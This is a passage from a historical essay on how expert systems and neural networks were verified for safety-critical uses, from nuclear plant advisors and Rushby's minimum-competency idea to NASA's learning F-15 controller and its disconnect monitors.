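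There was also disagreement about which tasks to give computers. Uhrig thought expert systems could be especially valuable in extremely rare and severe accidents, which lie outside most operators' training. Only a few people in the United States could assess the state of a reactor's containment under accident conditions, and a program might make their knowledge available to any plant at any hour. The IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It assigns computers to handle large quantities of data and tasks that need accuracy and repetition, but considers human flexibility and judgement essential in extreme accidents, because it is very difficult or impossible to specify in advance what a computer should do in them.

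Both positions have some merit. A program can pass on what specialists have learned about a type of severe accident to a crew that has never seen one. But it has no rules for an accident that nobody foresaw, and it may not detect that the accident is outside its field. The crew, too, may be unable to tell which kind of accident it is facing.

Automation could also take away the easy work and leave people with the hard decisions. The IAEA's 1998 report describes a plant that runs well with little involvement from its operators until something fails and a stressed, ill-informed person has to make important decisions. In *Lessons Learned from Pilot Errors Using Automated Systems in Advanced Technology Aircraft*, a study at the same Idaho laboratory, Nelson, Byers and colleagues report a similar problem in cockpits, where automation reduced pilots' workload mainly when it was already low, for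 example during long periods of cruise.

### What became of operator support

The 1998 report came out of a meeting in Manchester in July 1996 and shows how far the technology had come since Three Mile Island. By then the nuclear industry had numerous applications, and some countries had developed alarm displays that filtered the signals, programs that detected loose parts in the reactor, and tools for monitoring accidents. Neural networks had also become a possible source of diagnoses, alongside expert systems. But the operator was expected to remain the key decision maker "for the foreseeable future".

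At the meeting, Fandrich and Metzner of Siemens presented one of these applications, DIWA, which monitored water chemistry in power plants. It took measurements at intervals from one second to 30 minutes and used rules to look for developing faults. An expert's rule might refer to "high" conductivity without giving an exact limit, so the system assigned each measurement a number from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the word. It then gave a diagnosis, its degree of confidence and a list of recommended actions. DIWA was meant to catch a fault well before it became serious enough for the protection system to shut down the plant, so that people had more time to judge the advice than they would in an emergency.

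Keeping the rules up to date was harder than developers had hoped. The IAEA's report mentions systems that let plant staff enter their own rules about causes and effects, so that no specialists in writing rules would be needed. But the rule language was complex, the checking procedures were elaborate and the interface was poor, so some plant engineers became specialists in writing rules themselves.

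The report did not recommend using expert systems in safety-related situations for closed-loop operation, in which a program acts without a person's approval. It said an acceptable case for using them in safety-critical applications was still some time away. Commercial tools still could not guarantee a response time, and no reliable method of verification and validation had been fully developed.

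The IAEA's report called for a safety case for any expert system in a safety-related role, even one that only gave advice. A regulator would probably ask whether the system was the operator's only source of advice, what would happen if the operator acted on bad advice, and how the developers justified any numerical claim about its reliability. Specialists were discussing these questions about assurance in 1996, during the eight years for which Silva Neto and colleagues found no assurance papers.

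## How were expert systems checked before anyone relied on them?

Researchers were already arguing about how to assure AI programs in the 1980s, though the earliest assurance paper that Silva Neto and colleagues found dates from 1994. David Parnas, a software engineer, was one of the sharpest critics. In 1985 he wrote a series of short essays against the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American defence against nuclear missiles. Some people hoped that AI would help with its software. Parnas replied that the term "AI" had two meanings. The first was any program that solved a problem previously thought to need human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, though it used ordinary scientific methods. The second was programming with heuristics, the rules of thumb that experts say they follow, and he considered this approach dangerous.

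He objected mainly to how people wrote heuristic programs. They asked experts for their rules, tried the program, and added a rule whenever they found a case it did not handle. Such rules, he wrote, "turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and the finished program is hard to predict. He trusted these programs even less than badly structured conventional ones.

Parnas argued from programs he had examined himself, since nobody had collected systematic data on how often AI software failed. But people who wanted to use the technology took his criticism seriously. John Rushby, of the California research institute SRI International, quoted it in the introduction to *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988). He wrote the report for NASA, which was interested in expert systems that could diagnose faults in an aircraft or advise its pilots on fuel. Rushby argued that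 nobody should use such software in serious situations without compelling evidence that it could be trusted, and most of the report discusses possible sources of that evidence.

### What counts as a failure?

A tester has to be able to recognize a wrong answer. That is easy for a payroll program, but Rushby found that AI software generally had no written requirements to compare its answers with. Developers often could not say in advance what the program should be able to do, because they were finding out by building it. A wrong diagnosis may also look reasonable until the autopsy, or until a mechanic strips down the engine. Rushby cites Green and Keyes, who described a vicious circle in 1987 in which nobody required verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because nobody required it.

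Rushby addressed this problem by splitting the requirements into two kinds. Service requirements cover things such as input formats, processing speed and explanations, and developers can state them as precisely as for any other software. Competency requirements concern the program's knowledge or skill. He divided these into desired competency (how well the program should perform) and minimum competency (how badly it is allowed to perform).

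His example is AALPS, an SRI program that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. The desired competency was a nearly optimal plan, but an optimal plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. The minimum competency was much easier to state. Crews might drop the equipment by parachute, so the aircraft had to stay balanced while they moved heavy loads inside it and pushed them out. A separate conventional program could check any AALPS plan without information about how it was produced. It would calculate the centre of gravity at each stage of unloading and reject the plan if the aircraft would go out of balance.

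In a workshop paper, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Rushby (1988) wrote that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it works. The techniques that make software work well may not be the best for showing that it cannot go badly wrong.

The approach is most convincing when a simple calculation can detect a dangerous output, as with the loading plans. It is harder to apply to diagnosis or classification, where there may be no independent way to recognize a wrong answer. Rushby suggested partial requirements for these cases. For example, a program that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile must answer "hostile" if the aircraft has locked its fire-control radar onto you. This rules out one disastrous error, but only because someone anticipated it. A program can also meet a minimum requirement without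 being useful, as a planner would if it avoided unbalancing the aircraft by never loading anything.

### Finding faults by inspecting the rules

Developers can find some faults in an expert system without running it. Suppose that a small program gives advice about a valve that lets coolant into a machine. Its sensors report pressure as low or normal, temperature as normal or high, and the pump as running or stopped. It has six rules:

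> 1. If pressure is low and the pump is running, then suspect a leak.
> 2. If there is a suspected leak, then close the valve.
> 3. If pressure is low and the pump is running, then close the valve.
> 4. If temperature is high, then open the valve.
> 5. If temperature is critical, then shut down the machine.
> 6. If pressure is normal and temperature is normal, then leave the valve alone.

Each rule looks sensible. Three inputs with two values each give eight situations, so it is easy to work out what the program will advise in each.

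| Pressure | Pump | Temperature | Rules that apply | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Running | Normal | 1, 2, 3 | Close |
| Low | Running | High | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Close and open |
| Low | Stopped | Normal | None | None |
| Low | Stopped | High | 4 | Open |
| Normal | Running | Normal | 6 | Leave alone |
| Normal | Running | High | 4 | Open |
| Normal | Stopped | Normal | 6 | Leave alone |
| Normal | Stopped | High | 4 | Open |

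The second row contains a contradiction. A checking program can find it without the table by collecting all the conditions that lead to each conclusion. "Close" requires low pressure and a running pump, whether it follows from rules 1 and 2 or from rule 3. "Open" requires a high temperature. The checker then tests whether both sets of conditions can hold at once, and here they can.

The third row is a missing case. To find it, the checker combines the conditions for all three pieces of advice about the valve and tests whether they cover every possible situation. They omit low pressure with a stopped pump and a normal temperature. Gaps like this can be very small. Rushby discusses a published example in which, under one condition, the rules covered readings below 6 and above 6 but not exactly 6. SRI's theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, could not prove that the rules covered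 everything until Rushby changed "less than 6" to "6 or less". It then found the proof in a couple of seconds.

Rule 3 is redundant. To detect this, the checker removes it, takes as given that pressure is low and the pump is running, and tests whether the remaining rules lead to the same conclusion. They do, because rule 1 gives a suspected leak and rule 2 then closes the valve. The redundancy is harmless for now, but if an engineer later changes rule 2 to "alert the operator" and forgets about rule 3, the program will still close the valve.

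Rule 5 is unreachable because it applies only when the temperature sensor reports "critical", which the sensor never does. The checker finds this by comparing the values in each rule with the values that the sensors can produce. Rule 5 may well be the most important rule in the program, but ordinary use would never show that it does not work.

*Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece's survey of North American research, dates the first tool of this kind to 1982. Researchers at Stanford built it for ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer treatment. It sorted the rules by the conclusion they reached and made a table of the possible combinations of conditions, much like the one above. Over the next ten years, Lockheed, AT&T Bell Laboratories, Boeing and Concordia University in Montreal worked on more powerful tools, two of which found faults in expert systems that companies were already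 using.

The early tools compared rules two at a time, looking for pairs with the same conditions and opposite conclusions. They would have missed the contradiction in the coolant program, because no two of its rules form such a pair. Rushby gives a five-rule example that they would have missed for the same reason. Later tools followed whole chains of rules, but they still depended on people for some of the facts. Lockheed's EVA, for instance, could detect a conflict between "male" and "not male", but it could report one between "male" and "pregnant" only after someone had declared them incompatible.

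The meaning of "contradiction" was also a problem. The rules "if there is a leak, the valve is closed" and "if temperature is high, the valve is open" are consistent as statements in ordinary logic, since both are true whenever the machine is cool and has no leak. But they conflict as instructions to a program when the machine is both leaking and hot. Rushby complained that none of the checking methods he reviewed formally defined consistency and completeness, so it was unclear what passing a check showed about a rule base.

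Even a perfect checker could not show whether the program's advice is safe. Suppose the developers remove the contradiction by changing rule 4 to "if temperature is high and there is no suspected leak, then open the valve". The program now advises closing the valve on a hot, leaking machine, and the checker no longer reports a contradiction there. That advice may be right if the coolant is flammable, but it could be disastrous if the machine needs all its coolant, as the reactor at Three Mile Island did when its operators cut back the cooling water. The rules are consistent in both cases, and only someone who understands the machine can tell which version is safe.

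Rushby describes a comparison by Pearce that suggests how much these checks could miss. Pearce compared two expert systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. The first had 110 handwritten rules. A checking program found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The second had 75 rules, which a computer had generated from a model of how the power supply worked. The checker found no problems, the system diagnosed all 14 failures, and development took half as long.

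The comparison is small. Even if the two systems were equally good, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that all four cases on which they differed favoured the same one. But engineers could also examine the model behind the generated system, which is easier to understand than a list of rules. Rushby concluded that rule checkers dealt with the symptoms of unreliability rather than its causes. For critical applications, he recommended giving up rule-based systems that had no causal model behind them.

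### Why testers could not try everything

The table for the coolant valve has eight rows, and each additional on-off input doubles the number of rows. The Savannah River reactors have roughly 5.5 × 10⁷⁰ alarm patterns, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need more than 10⁵⁴ years to try them all.

Faster hardware hardly helps. In one year, that computer could test every combination of 54 alarms, and a computer a thousand times as fast could do the same for only 64. Few of these combinations would ever occur in a real plant, but testers would have to know which ones, and accidents tend to produce combinations nobody expected.

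Rushby makes the same argument with a much smaller program, a toy expert system that packs groceries. It handles six products, and he considers only three of its rules. If a customer buys up to 100 items, he calculates, exhaustive testing would take about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ tests. This counts the same groceries in a different order as a different test, because order can matter in an expert system. When several rules apply at once, the inference engine has to choose one, and its choice may depend on small details of how the facts are arranged. If order made no difference, there would be only about 1.7 billion distinct purchases, which a computer could test.

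Testers therefore had to choose their cases. Rushby proposed that they at least make every rule apply once and fail to apply once, and that they repeat tests with different strategies for choosing between rules. He also recommended changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output changed much, because AI programs could give very different answers to very similar questions. Physical equipment allowed an even better method, in which engineers insert a fault into a mathematical model of a circuit, calculate the symptoms, give these to the expert system and check whether it names the right fault. A computer can do this thousands of times without a human judge, though the results are only as good as the model.

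### Proving a limit instead

A mathematical proof can cover all the cases at once, as Rushby shows with the grocery example. A bag breaks at 30 pounds and is full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small ones up to 2. An empty bag is safe, so the proof only has to show that no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one.

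The first rule puts large items into bags that contain only large items and are not yet full, so these bags can weigh at most 6 × 4 = 24 pounds. The second rule does the same with medium items, so those bags can also weigh at most 12 × 2 = 24 pounds. The third rule puts a small item into any bag that is not full. A bag with 14 small items may weigh 28 pounds and still have plenty of room, and the next item can bring it to 30. The proof fails at this rule because the program measures how full a bag is by volume, while bags break because of weight.

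Rushby thought that developers could use such proofs to establish minimum competency, even where nobody could specify the best answer. *Formal verification of AI software* (Rushby and Whitehurst, 1989) defined consistency formally, which the earlier checkers had not done, and identified two ways to specify what an expert system should do. One is constraint satisfaction, in which the specification lists the conditions that an acceptable answer must meet, as with the balance of the loaded aircraft. The other is model inversion. A model of a machine predicts symptoms from faults, and a diagnostic program has to work backwards from the symptoms to a fault that would produce them.

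These specifications can be checked mathematically, but they require a good set of constraints or a good model, and much of the appeal of expert systems was that they could be built without either. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, examined a more realistic case, a prototype that looked for faults in the jet-propelled backpack that let astronauts fly outside the Space Shuttle. Preece nevertheless found that most attempts to adapt formal methods of this kind, including SRI's, had dealt only with "toy" systems. The one exception he names is IBM, which had adapted its Cleanroom software development method to an industrial-scale application.

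### Using experts as the standard

Fields such as medicine often had no model to test expert systems against, so developers compared their programs with people. The best-known comparison involved MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatment for infections. Its developers mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and asked a panel of experts to judge them without knowing which came from the program. The experts approved 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, and none of the people scored higher than 62.5%.

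Hiding the source was important because experts who know they are judging a computer may let their opinion of computers influence their ratings. Scores also need a human comparison, since 65% looks poor until one sees how the people did. But the evaluation used only ten cases, and a program that makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of ten has a 35% chance of making none in ten randomly chosen cases. Rushby observed that evaluations like this could show that a program was capable of expert performance, but not how often it performed badly.

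Testing more cases would have taken a great deal of expert time. In an early evaluation of MYCIN, it took a year for all the experts to return their booklets. Experts could also disagree, so developers had to decide whether to judge a system against the true answer, which they might never learn, or against the opinion of a particular group.

R1, the program that configured VAX computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was tested less thoroughly than planned before it went into routine use. Parnas described it as the success story that everybody cited, but he had read that it had become a maintenance nightmare. The original plan was to have 12 experts examine 50 orders at a time until R1 was accurate enough. Instead, they examined only the last ten orders received each time, and many of these were trivial. After five rounds, the developers decided that R1 was ready for routine use.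 A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. The experts who tested it had not agreed on the right way to configure a computer, and nobody had involved the people who assembled the computers enough to learn which details mattered to them.

As a cheaper check, Rushby also suggested comparing expert systems with simple formulas. Psychologists had found that a weighted sum of a few measurements could often match an expert's judgement, and sometimes beat it. A study of hailstorm forecasts compared an expert system with such formulas on 453 cases. The expert system's skill score, which measures how closely forecasts track what actually happens, was 0.38. The best formula scored 0.36, at a tiny fraction of the cost. A formula cannot explain its results or recognize an exceptional case, but when an expert system is hardly more accurate than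 a formula, its accuracy alone does not justify the work of checking its many rules.

### What developers did in practice

By 1991, developers could check expert systems with a considerable number of methods, and NASA and IBM surveyed how many of these methods were in use. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, summarizes the results for projects at NASA, other government agencies and companies. Fewer than half of the projects had any documented requirements. More than 60% reported difficulty determining whether their tests covered enough, but the interviews showed that many developers did not know the existing techniques for this. The developers were often subject-matter experts with little programming experience. The systems in use were generally less accurate or reliable than their users and developers had expected,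 although the survey could not establish whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high.

This supports the earlier view of Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, that the main difficulty lay in how people developed expert systems rather than in the programs themselves. They argued that verification was possible if developers documented their requirements properly.

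NASA and IBM responded with a four-day workshop that covered more than fifty techniques. When the organizers contacted some of the participants several weeks later, most had not yet had a chance to use any of them. The organizers then worked directly with two projects. One was a program that helped flight controllers monitor the Space Shuttle's electrical equipment. Its developers had been testing it with simulations and about ten special cases, and considered testing finished when it passed them all. With help, they drafted requirements and a design document, but did not keep to the new approach as well as French and colleagues had hoped. The other project never got far enough for anyone to assess whether its prototypes were correct. French and colleagues call their results "moderately successful at best" and blame the short time and the lack of any process that could make developers continue.

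The nuclear industry had a regulator that could demand more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) jointly paid for a project on how to check expert systems for nuclear plants. An early description, *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications*, identifies certification of the knowledge base as the major concern and predicts that this will need new techniques. The project's final report, the eight-volume *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software* (Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, 1995), offers 16 packages of guidelines and 11 sets of procedures, chosen according to the type of system, the component and the stage of development. Most of the techniques in the *Guidelines* also apply to conventional software, so much of the problem was less specific to AI than it had first seemed.

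Even with the guidelines, the specialists who met in Manchester the following year still saw no fully developed method for checking expert systems. This may be partly because the guidelines listed checks for developers to make, while a regulator also had to decide how much risk remained after a system had passed them. Even when an expert system had consistent rules and good test results, the regulator had no credible failure rate to compare with the limits for a safety function.

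The bibliography by Miller and colleagues also helps explain why Silva Neto and colleagues found no papers from some years. It lists papers from workshops on checking knowledge-based systems, held at major AI conferences in 1988, 1989 and 1990, but the search by Silva Neto and colleagues did not include the terms usually used for that subject.

### Which ideas lasted

In their book on medical AI, *Safe and Sound* (2000), John Fox and Subrata Das combined conventional software engineering with programs that could reason about hazards during a patient's treatment. A check before delivery covers only the situations developers foresee. A program that monitors treatment may detect a dangerous combination that arises later, but its knowledge of hazards can also be wrong or incomplete.

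Rushby's idea of minimum competency has lasted the longest. French and colleagues adopted it directly for NASA's projects. It also closely resembles what engineers now call a safety envelope, a conventional limit that blocks or replaces unsafe outputs from a learned component. The separate program that checks an aircraft's balance would work just as well if a neural network had produced the loading plan.

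Rushby's advice to change inputs slightly and watch for large changes in the output resembles later research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a neural network go wrong. His proposal that tests should exercise every rule resembles later attempts to measure how many of a network's units a set of tests activates. The later researchers may well have arrived at these ideas independently, since anyone who tests a program without a full specification faces similar problems.

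The checks for contradictory, redundant, unreachable and missing rules were harder to reuse because they require rules that a person or another program can read, and a neural network has none. Developers who replaced an expert system with a network therefore lost the most practical known method for finding faults before running the program.

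## What changed when neural networks entered the control loop?

During the 1990s, some researchers began to use neural networks to control machines as well as advise people. In *Neural network control of a gas turbine*, Nabney and Cressy (1996) used them to control a simulated engine of the type that powers commercial aircraft. Their controllers regulated thrust and had to keep other engine variables within safe ranges. An operator can reject a network's diagnosis, but nobody has time to review each command to an engine, so any error in the network directly affects the machine.

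Neural networks entered the control loop gradually. Silva Neto and colleagues discuss an early network by Wei that used video recordings of human drivers to learn when it was safe to change lanes. It was part of the move towards control, but it only made recommendations while the driver still steered.

### Why the old checks no longer worked

The rule checkers of the 1980s could not check neural networks, which have no rules to compare. A network's behaviour depends on all its weights together, so an engineer learns almost nothing about what the network will do from reading a single weight.

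Engineers could still test a network, but the tests did not show how it would behave on inputs between the examples. Suppose a network is meant to return the number it receives, and all the training and test examples are whole numbers. The function f(x) = x passes every test. So does g(x) = x + 5 sin(πx), because the sine term is zero at every whole number. But at x = 2.5, f gives 2.5 and g gives 7.5. Real networks rarely fail in such a regular pattern, but the difficulty is the same. With a conventional program, an engineer can read the code to find out what happens between the test cases.

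Learning in operation adds a further problem, because a network's safety case describes it as it was when engineers tested it. In the toy engine network described earlier, the training step on Engine B pushed the estimate for the faulty Engine A below 0.5. If the network raises an alarm above 0.5, a test on Engine A would produce a correct alarm before that step and miss the fault afterwards, even though nobody had changed the software. Batarseh and colleagues quote a 2006 warning by Taylor that errors in such systems "may manifest themselves because of autonomous changes".

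The simplest remedy is to stop the learning before delivery. The evidence then stays valid, but the network can no longer adjust to a worn engine or a damaged wing, and that ability was often the reason for using a network. Developers who wanted to keep it needed limits that would hold no matter what the network learned.

Some specialists doubted that anyone could assure such systems. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) cites M. Rodd's 1995 article "Safe AI—is this possible?" as an early use of the term "Safe AI". In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) complained that there were no trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems, and no way to specify a network that was "not open to misinterpretation". They found it tempting to believe that proving a network met such a specification would be relatively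 easy. A master's thesis by Paven (1996) at Aston University also found no established method to verify and validate systems with embedded neural networks.

Industry had found uses for neural networks all the same. Lisboa reviewed these uses for the UK Health and Safety Executive in *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks* (2001). Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cite his review and list medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas of use, but say the networks had only advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. The expert systems in nuclear plants had also been only advisory.

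### Fuzzy rules as limits

Kurd and Kelly were safety researchers at the University of York. In 2003 they set out what a safety case for a neural network would have to show:

- The network performs the intended function, or a part of it that engineers have shown to be safe.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that new learning does not spoil anything it previously got right.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, if the application requires this.
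- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Good test scores could not establish all this. Developers often raised the scores by combining several networks built by different methods, but Kurd and Kelly object that engineers still could not determine what function each network computed. The British defence standard for safety-related software, 00-55, divided safety arguments into those from analysis and those from testing, and developers could offer only the second kind for neural networks.

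Their solution was the "safety-critical artificial neural network", a hybrid that stores what it knows as fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule can apply partly, to a degree between 0 and 1. A simplified fuel controller might have two of them:

> If the engine is cool, set the fuel flow to 80 (limit: 100).
> If the engine is hot, set the fuel flow to 50 (limit: 60).

If an engine counts as half cool and half hot, the controller averages the two settings, 80 and 50, to get 65. Training can change these settings but not the limits on them. The output is always a weighted average of the settings, whose upper limits are 100 and 60, so for this engine it can never exceed (100 + 60)/2 = 80, whatever the network learns. Engineers can read the rules and derive the limits from a hazard analysis before training begins.

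Both limits can be right for the engines they describe and still permit a dangerous output between the rules. If a half-hot engine can tolerate a flow of only 70, the permitted output of 80 is too high. An engineer would have to notice this and add a rule for the middle of the range.

Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied the method to a jet engine in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*. The network could adapt as the engine deteriorated, and they claim it was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. Their results come from a simulated engine, so the study shows how to build the safety argument but gives no failure rate for real use.

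Nabney and Cressy had already simulated neural control of an engine in 1996, so Silva Neto and colleagues are too generous in crediting this work with introducing the possibility of AI in the control loop of safety-critical systems. The work's more original contribution was to choose the type of network for the safety argument it allowed, and then see how much performance remained.

Kurd, Kelly and colleagues later pointed out, in *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control*, that an unexpected change in operating conditions can also make fixed limits wrong. For example, if a blocked cooling duct means that a hot engine can tolerate a flow of only 40, the network could stay within its limit of 60 and still destroy the engine. They proposed managing the risk while the engine runs, but that requires the system to recognize that conditions have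 changed, which is itself difficult to assure.

### A learning network in a fighter aircraft

NASA put a neural network into the controls of a heavily modified F-15 fighter as part of its Intelligent Flight Control System, and in 2006 pilots flew the aircraft while the network learned. NASA designed the system to keep a damaged aircraft controllable without any input specifying what had failed.

In one series of tests, the flight computers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable horizontal surfaces at the tail. These surfaces provide most of the aircraft's control in pitch (nose up or down) and in roll. With one of them frozen, a pull on the stick produces only half the expected pitching force and also rolls the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how the system responded:

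1. It converted the pilot's stick movement into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would make.
2. It used a simplified model of the F-15 to calculate which positions of the control surfaces would produce that rotation.
3. It measured the difference between the desired and the actual rotation, and a conventional controller corrected for this error.
4. Three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw (nose left or right), learned from the error and added corrections of their own.

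Each network multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. Eighty times a second, it changed each weight by roughly

ΔW = −G × e × B × Δt

where e is the error, B is the input that belongs to the weight, G sets the speed of learning and Δt is 0.0125 seconds. A further term restrained the growth of the weights. Engineers also set a maximum for each weight and gave the networks "dead zones", so that they ignored small errors. To choose the dead zones, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and took 120% of the errors they observed.

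#### How NASA confined the network

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the safeguards around an improved version of the controller. The networks ran on a single research computer without a backup, while the aircraft's normal flight controls had four redundant channels. The worst failure the engineers considered was a "hardover", a false command that quickly drives a control surface to one side and holds it there. The normal flight computers therefore monitored the networks and could disconnect them, leaving the aircraft under its conventional control laws.

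The engineers first relied on fixed limits for quantities such as speed, altitude and acceleration. When they simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, or six times the acceleration of gravity. But the aircraft was already rotating, and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not react. The pilot had asked that disconnecting the network change the vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and the sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g.

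A second monitor, the floating limiter, solved the problem by tracking the network's commands over time with a moving window. Inside the window, the network could move the control surfaces as fast as their motors allowed. The window moved much more slowly, so a command that persisted in one direction soon reached the window's edge. The limiter then held the command to the window's speed, stopped the network's learning and started a timer. If the command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disconnected the network. With this monitor, the simulated hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

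Kurd and Kelly's requirement that a network must not produce hazardous outputs is hard to apply to flight control. A damaged aircraft sometimes needs a control surface to move quickly, but the same movement becomes dangerous if it lasts too long. A limit on individual outputs would therefore either block useful commands or allow a hardover.

The engineers then simulated each test manoeuvre repeatedly to calculate the forces on the airframe. They inserted a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. If a run exceeded 80% of the structure's design load, they did not fly that condition unless further analysis showed that the simulated stick movements had contributed to the excess. Without the floating limiter, one simulated failure produced more than 200% of the design load. But in a few cases the limiter disconnected the network almost as soon as the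 network came on.

NASA also tested the software against written requirements, with a test conductor and a witness judging each result pass or fail. Engineers ran the same test case in the original design software, in the translated program code and on the flight computer, and compared the outputs. These checks could show that the computer carried out the learning procedure correctly, but not what the network would have learned after ten minutes with a particular pilot. A mathematical proof partly addressed this by guaranteeing that the tracking error and the network's weights would stay within bounds, although an aircraft can stay within such bounds and still be unpleasant or dangerous to fly.

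#### What the flights showed

Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position. They used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating below 4 counts as good handling.

| Left stabilator | Pilot | Without network | With network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2 | not applicable |
| Working | B | 2 | not applicable |
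| Frozen in its normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Frozen in its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° away | A | 3 | 2 |
| Frozen 2° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° away | A | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen 4° away | B | 3 | 4 in both |

The network brought no consistent improvement. It generally improved the pitch response, and in one flight Pilot A felt that the sluggishness had gone. In that flight it also reduced the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30%. But on two flights Pilot B experienced a roll oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. The pilots had also learned to cope with the frozen stabilator on their own, which left the network less to improve. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 with practice alone.

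Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight in the pitch network. This weight reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but it also distorted the roll response. According to their model of the aircraft, a larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the distortion. The roll network never learned that larger weight because all the roll errors during the task fell inside the dead zone, the range of errors it ignored to avoid learning too much. However, a smaller dead zone would make the network more sensitive to trivial errors.

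These flights also show why learning in operation is so hard to assure. Both pilots flew the same aircraft with the same failures, but the networks ended up with different weights. The pilots unknowingly moved the stick diagonally to compensate for the frozen surface, which affected the data the network learned from. A good result with Pilot A was therefore weak evidence about how the aircraft would behave with Pilot B.

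NASA's summaries are mixed. NASA wrote in its fact sheet that it expected the flights to prove both the technology's performance and the process for testing it. Slides by Bosworth report that the system mostly behaved as predicted and that turbulence did not disrupt the learning. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues conclude that the system had shown some promise in the earlier flights for handling damage that makes an aircraft unstable, but little or no benefit when a control surface failed. The promising result needs some caution because the real aircraft was more stable than NASA's model had predicted, which made the simulated damage milder than intended.

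The evidence for the safeguards is better, though it comes mostly from the simulator. Bosworth reports that the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive stick movements by the pilots, so those flights did not test whether a monitor would stop a network that was out of control. But Larson and colleagues found that their simulator closely reproduced a recorded flight, which makes its results for hardovers more credible.

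### Learning inside a safe region

The fixed limits on the F-15 failed because they accounted for the aircraft's present acceleration but not for where its momentum would take it. In 2012, Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin addressed this kind of problem on a quadcopter, a small helicopter with four rotors. They calculated in advance the region in which the quadcopter could still avoid danger, and let it learn only there. At the edge of the region, a safe controller took over from the learning program.

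A simplified case shows how to calculate such a region. Suppose a quadcopter flies towards a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 4 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, that is 2 metres. If the strongest expected gust reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the distance grows to about 2.7 metres. The safe controller must therefore take over at least 2.7 metres from the wall at this speed, and farther away at higher speeds.

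Inside the region, the learning program can try anything and the quadcopter will still have room to stop. The safety argument does not depend on the learning method, so engineers need not inspect the network or repeat their analysis each time its weights change. This gives stronger assurance for a system that learns in operation than testing could. But it requires a reliable model of how the machine moves and of the worst disturbance it will meet. A gust stronger than the one in the calculation would break the guarantee, just as a blocked cooling duct would undermine the limits on Kurd and Kelly's engine.

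The calculation also becomes much harder when it takes more numbers to describe a machine's state. If engineers divide each quantity into 100 steps, position and speed along one line give 10,000 combinations, and six quantities give a trillion. Some tasks, such as looking for tumours in X-rays, have no simple danger zone comparable to a wall at a known distance.

### Why the field stayed small

These projects produced several ideas that engineers could have used more widely, yet assurance papers remained rare until 2016. Silva Neto and colleagues describe most of the few papers from 2003 to 2007 and from 2012 as early, successful attempts to assess neural controllers or to design AI that fails safely. So a lack of good ideas does not seem to have been the main reason that papers were scarce.

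One reason was that few developers needed a safety case, so a published method for assuring a neural controller had hardly any users. The F-15 was a research aircraft with a test pilot, and people in a control room watched the network's weights. The jet engines were only simulated. Networks in commercial use were mostly used to give advice.

Regulators also had no recognized basis for accepting a neural controller. Kurd and Kelly describe a "complete absence" of analytical certification methods. This created the same kind of vicious circle as with expert systems. A company would not spend years on a neural controller that it might never be allowed to sell, and without such products there was little pressure to work out how to certify them.

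Conventional controllers also worked well enough for most purposes. The F-15 already had one to fall back on, and pilots mostly gave it ratings of 3 or 4 when flying with a frozen stabilator and no network. Kurd and Kelly themselves recommended neural networks only where conventional software could not offer the same advantages. For their jet engine, these were adaptation to wear and lower cost, which would have to justify a much more difficult safety case.

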